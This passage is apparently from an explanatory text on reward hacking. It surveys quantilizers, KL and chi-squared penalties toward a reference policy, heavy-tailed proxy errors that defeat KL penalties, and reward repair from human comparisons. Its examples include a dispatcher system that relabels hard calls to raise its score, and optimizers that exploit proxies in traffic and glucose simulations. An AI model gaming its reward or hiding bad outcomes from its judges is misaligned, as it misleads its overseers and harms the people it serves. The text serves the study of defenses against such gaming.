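The best fraction keeps all the good policies and removes the mediocre ones. A designer couldn't tell from the proxy scores alone that keeping 1 percent was too strict, so choosing the right fraction requires knowing roughly how common tricks are.

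The bound is useful only if disasters are rare in ordinary behaviour. Suppose human dispatchers relabel hard calls in one shift out of a hundred, and those shifts get the highest scores. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent would then relabel in every shift. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a quantilizer has a one in ten thousand chance of disaster per choice, then over ten thousand independent choices it has about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1 percent for ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer also can't do anything that the people whose behaviour it samples would never do, so it can't produce the inventions for which people might want a very capable machine.

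### Staying close to a reference policy

In a related method, the system maximizes its proxy objective minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Developers of language models already use this method. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines when it guarantees an improvement. As in the paper's definition of a hackable proxy, the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, under the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times while cars behave as human drivers do. But a system that maximizes average speed stops cars on the slip roads, which human drivers hardly ever do, so that traffic on the motorway can move freely.

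Their main theorem gives a minimum for the true improvement, with gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is based on the ratio of how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs under the reference policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The theorem applies only if every combination that occurs under the new policy also occurs under the reference policy.

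With a correlation of 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 must have a true gain of at least 0.375. If the proxy gain is 5 and χ² is 100, the minimum is −1.25, so the policy could be worse than the reference. A system that maximizes the right-hand side can avoid that result by staying closer to the reference.

Language-model developers usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose the reference policy does something 1% of the time and a new policy does it half the time. Then χ² is about 24 and the KL divergence is about 1.6. If the reference policy does it only 0.01% of the time, χ² rises to about 2,500, but the KL divergence rises only to 3.9. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much harsher on behaviour that is very rare under the reference policy.

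Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

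| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

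(For the language model, penalizing actions amounts to the same thing as penalizing situations and actions.)

The chi-squared penalty prevented a net loss in every task. It recovered about 85 percent of the improvement from optimizing the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because each one uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a proxy. A strength can be calculated from the theorem, but this requires the correlation r, which the designer would have to estimate by rating samples of the reference policy's behaviour. The language-model task also used a larger reward model in place of people's real preferences.

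Neither quantilizers nor these penalties quite preserve the expected-utility procedure. An expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to each of its possible outcomes, but a system with a KL penalty often does, because mixing its options keeps it closer to the reference policy. If these methods work, an incorrect proxy objective can still be useful as long as the system doesn't fully maximize it.

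### Rare and enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps a policy very close to the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, showed that whether it fails depends on the proxy's largest errors. An error distribution has a heavy tail if very large errors, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve or a similar distribution.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of an answer whose proxy score is too high by at least x is 1/x³. An error of at least a million then has a chance of one in 10¹⁸. Now suppose a new policy gives such an answer one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average proxy score rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.03. By choosing answers with even larger errors and giving them less often, the policy could raise the score without limit while the divergence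 shrank towards zero. Its true value would hardly change, since it matches the reference at least 999 times out of a thousand.

The word "catastrophic" in the title overstates the harm, which is only that optimization achieves nothing. The harm would be worse if the rare answers were themselves dangerous. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors have light tails and are independent of true value, relaxing the penalty can raise true value without limit. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but they warned that future reward sources might not.

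In this example the chi-squared penalty would stop the policy, because the square root of χ² is about a million, a thousand times the gain in score. That protection requires the proxy's scores to have finite variance, as the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues assumes. If the chance of an error above x were 1/x, the variance would be infinite and the chi-squared penalty could fail too.

### Repairing the reward

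These penalties leave the objective wrong and limit the damage. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tries to correct it, much as Silver and Sutton proposed to adjust a reward from users' reports. The designer supplies a proxy reward and a reference policy, which can be mediocre. The method then repeats a cycle:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show people pairs of complete runs, one by that policy and one by the reference policy, and ask which is better.
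3. Learn a correction that, when added to the original reward, fits all the answers so far.

Many corrections to the reward would fit people's choices, so it matters which one the method selects. Suppose the dispatcher raises its score by relabelling hard calls, the reference policy dispatches honestly, and people prefer the honest run. The method could raise the reward for honest dispatch or lower the reward for relabelling. It favours lowering the reward, on the assumption that most gaming occurs because the reward is too generous somewhere. It is also designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already agrees with people's choices. Both biases weaken over the cycles, in case the assumption is wrong. Comparing complete runs also reduces the danger of confusing means with ends, because people can see how each run turned out.

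The method matched or beat the alternatives on simulated tasks known for reward gaming, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. This suggests that a faulty reward may need correcting in only a few places, which would make many specification failures incidental. But in these experiments a formula based on the true reward generated the comparisons, so the simulated judges had no systematic biases. Human judges who overlooked the relabelled calls would have approved of the dishonest run.

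Unlike a quantilizer, the repaired system can optimize fully once its reward is good enough, so it need not give up performance permanently. But each cycle first trains a policy on a reward that may still be wrong, and people have to see what that policy does. This is safe in a simulator that reproduces the relevant consequences, but in the open world the first serious error could be irreversible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* points out that constraining the agent instead limits what it can achieve. To reduce risk without that loss, the paper suggests learning preferences continuously, with the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. It leaves to future work whether this would prevent catastrophe.
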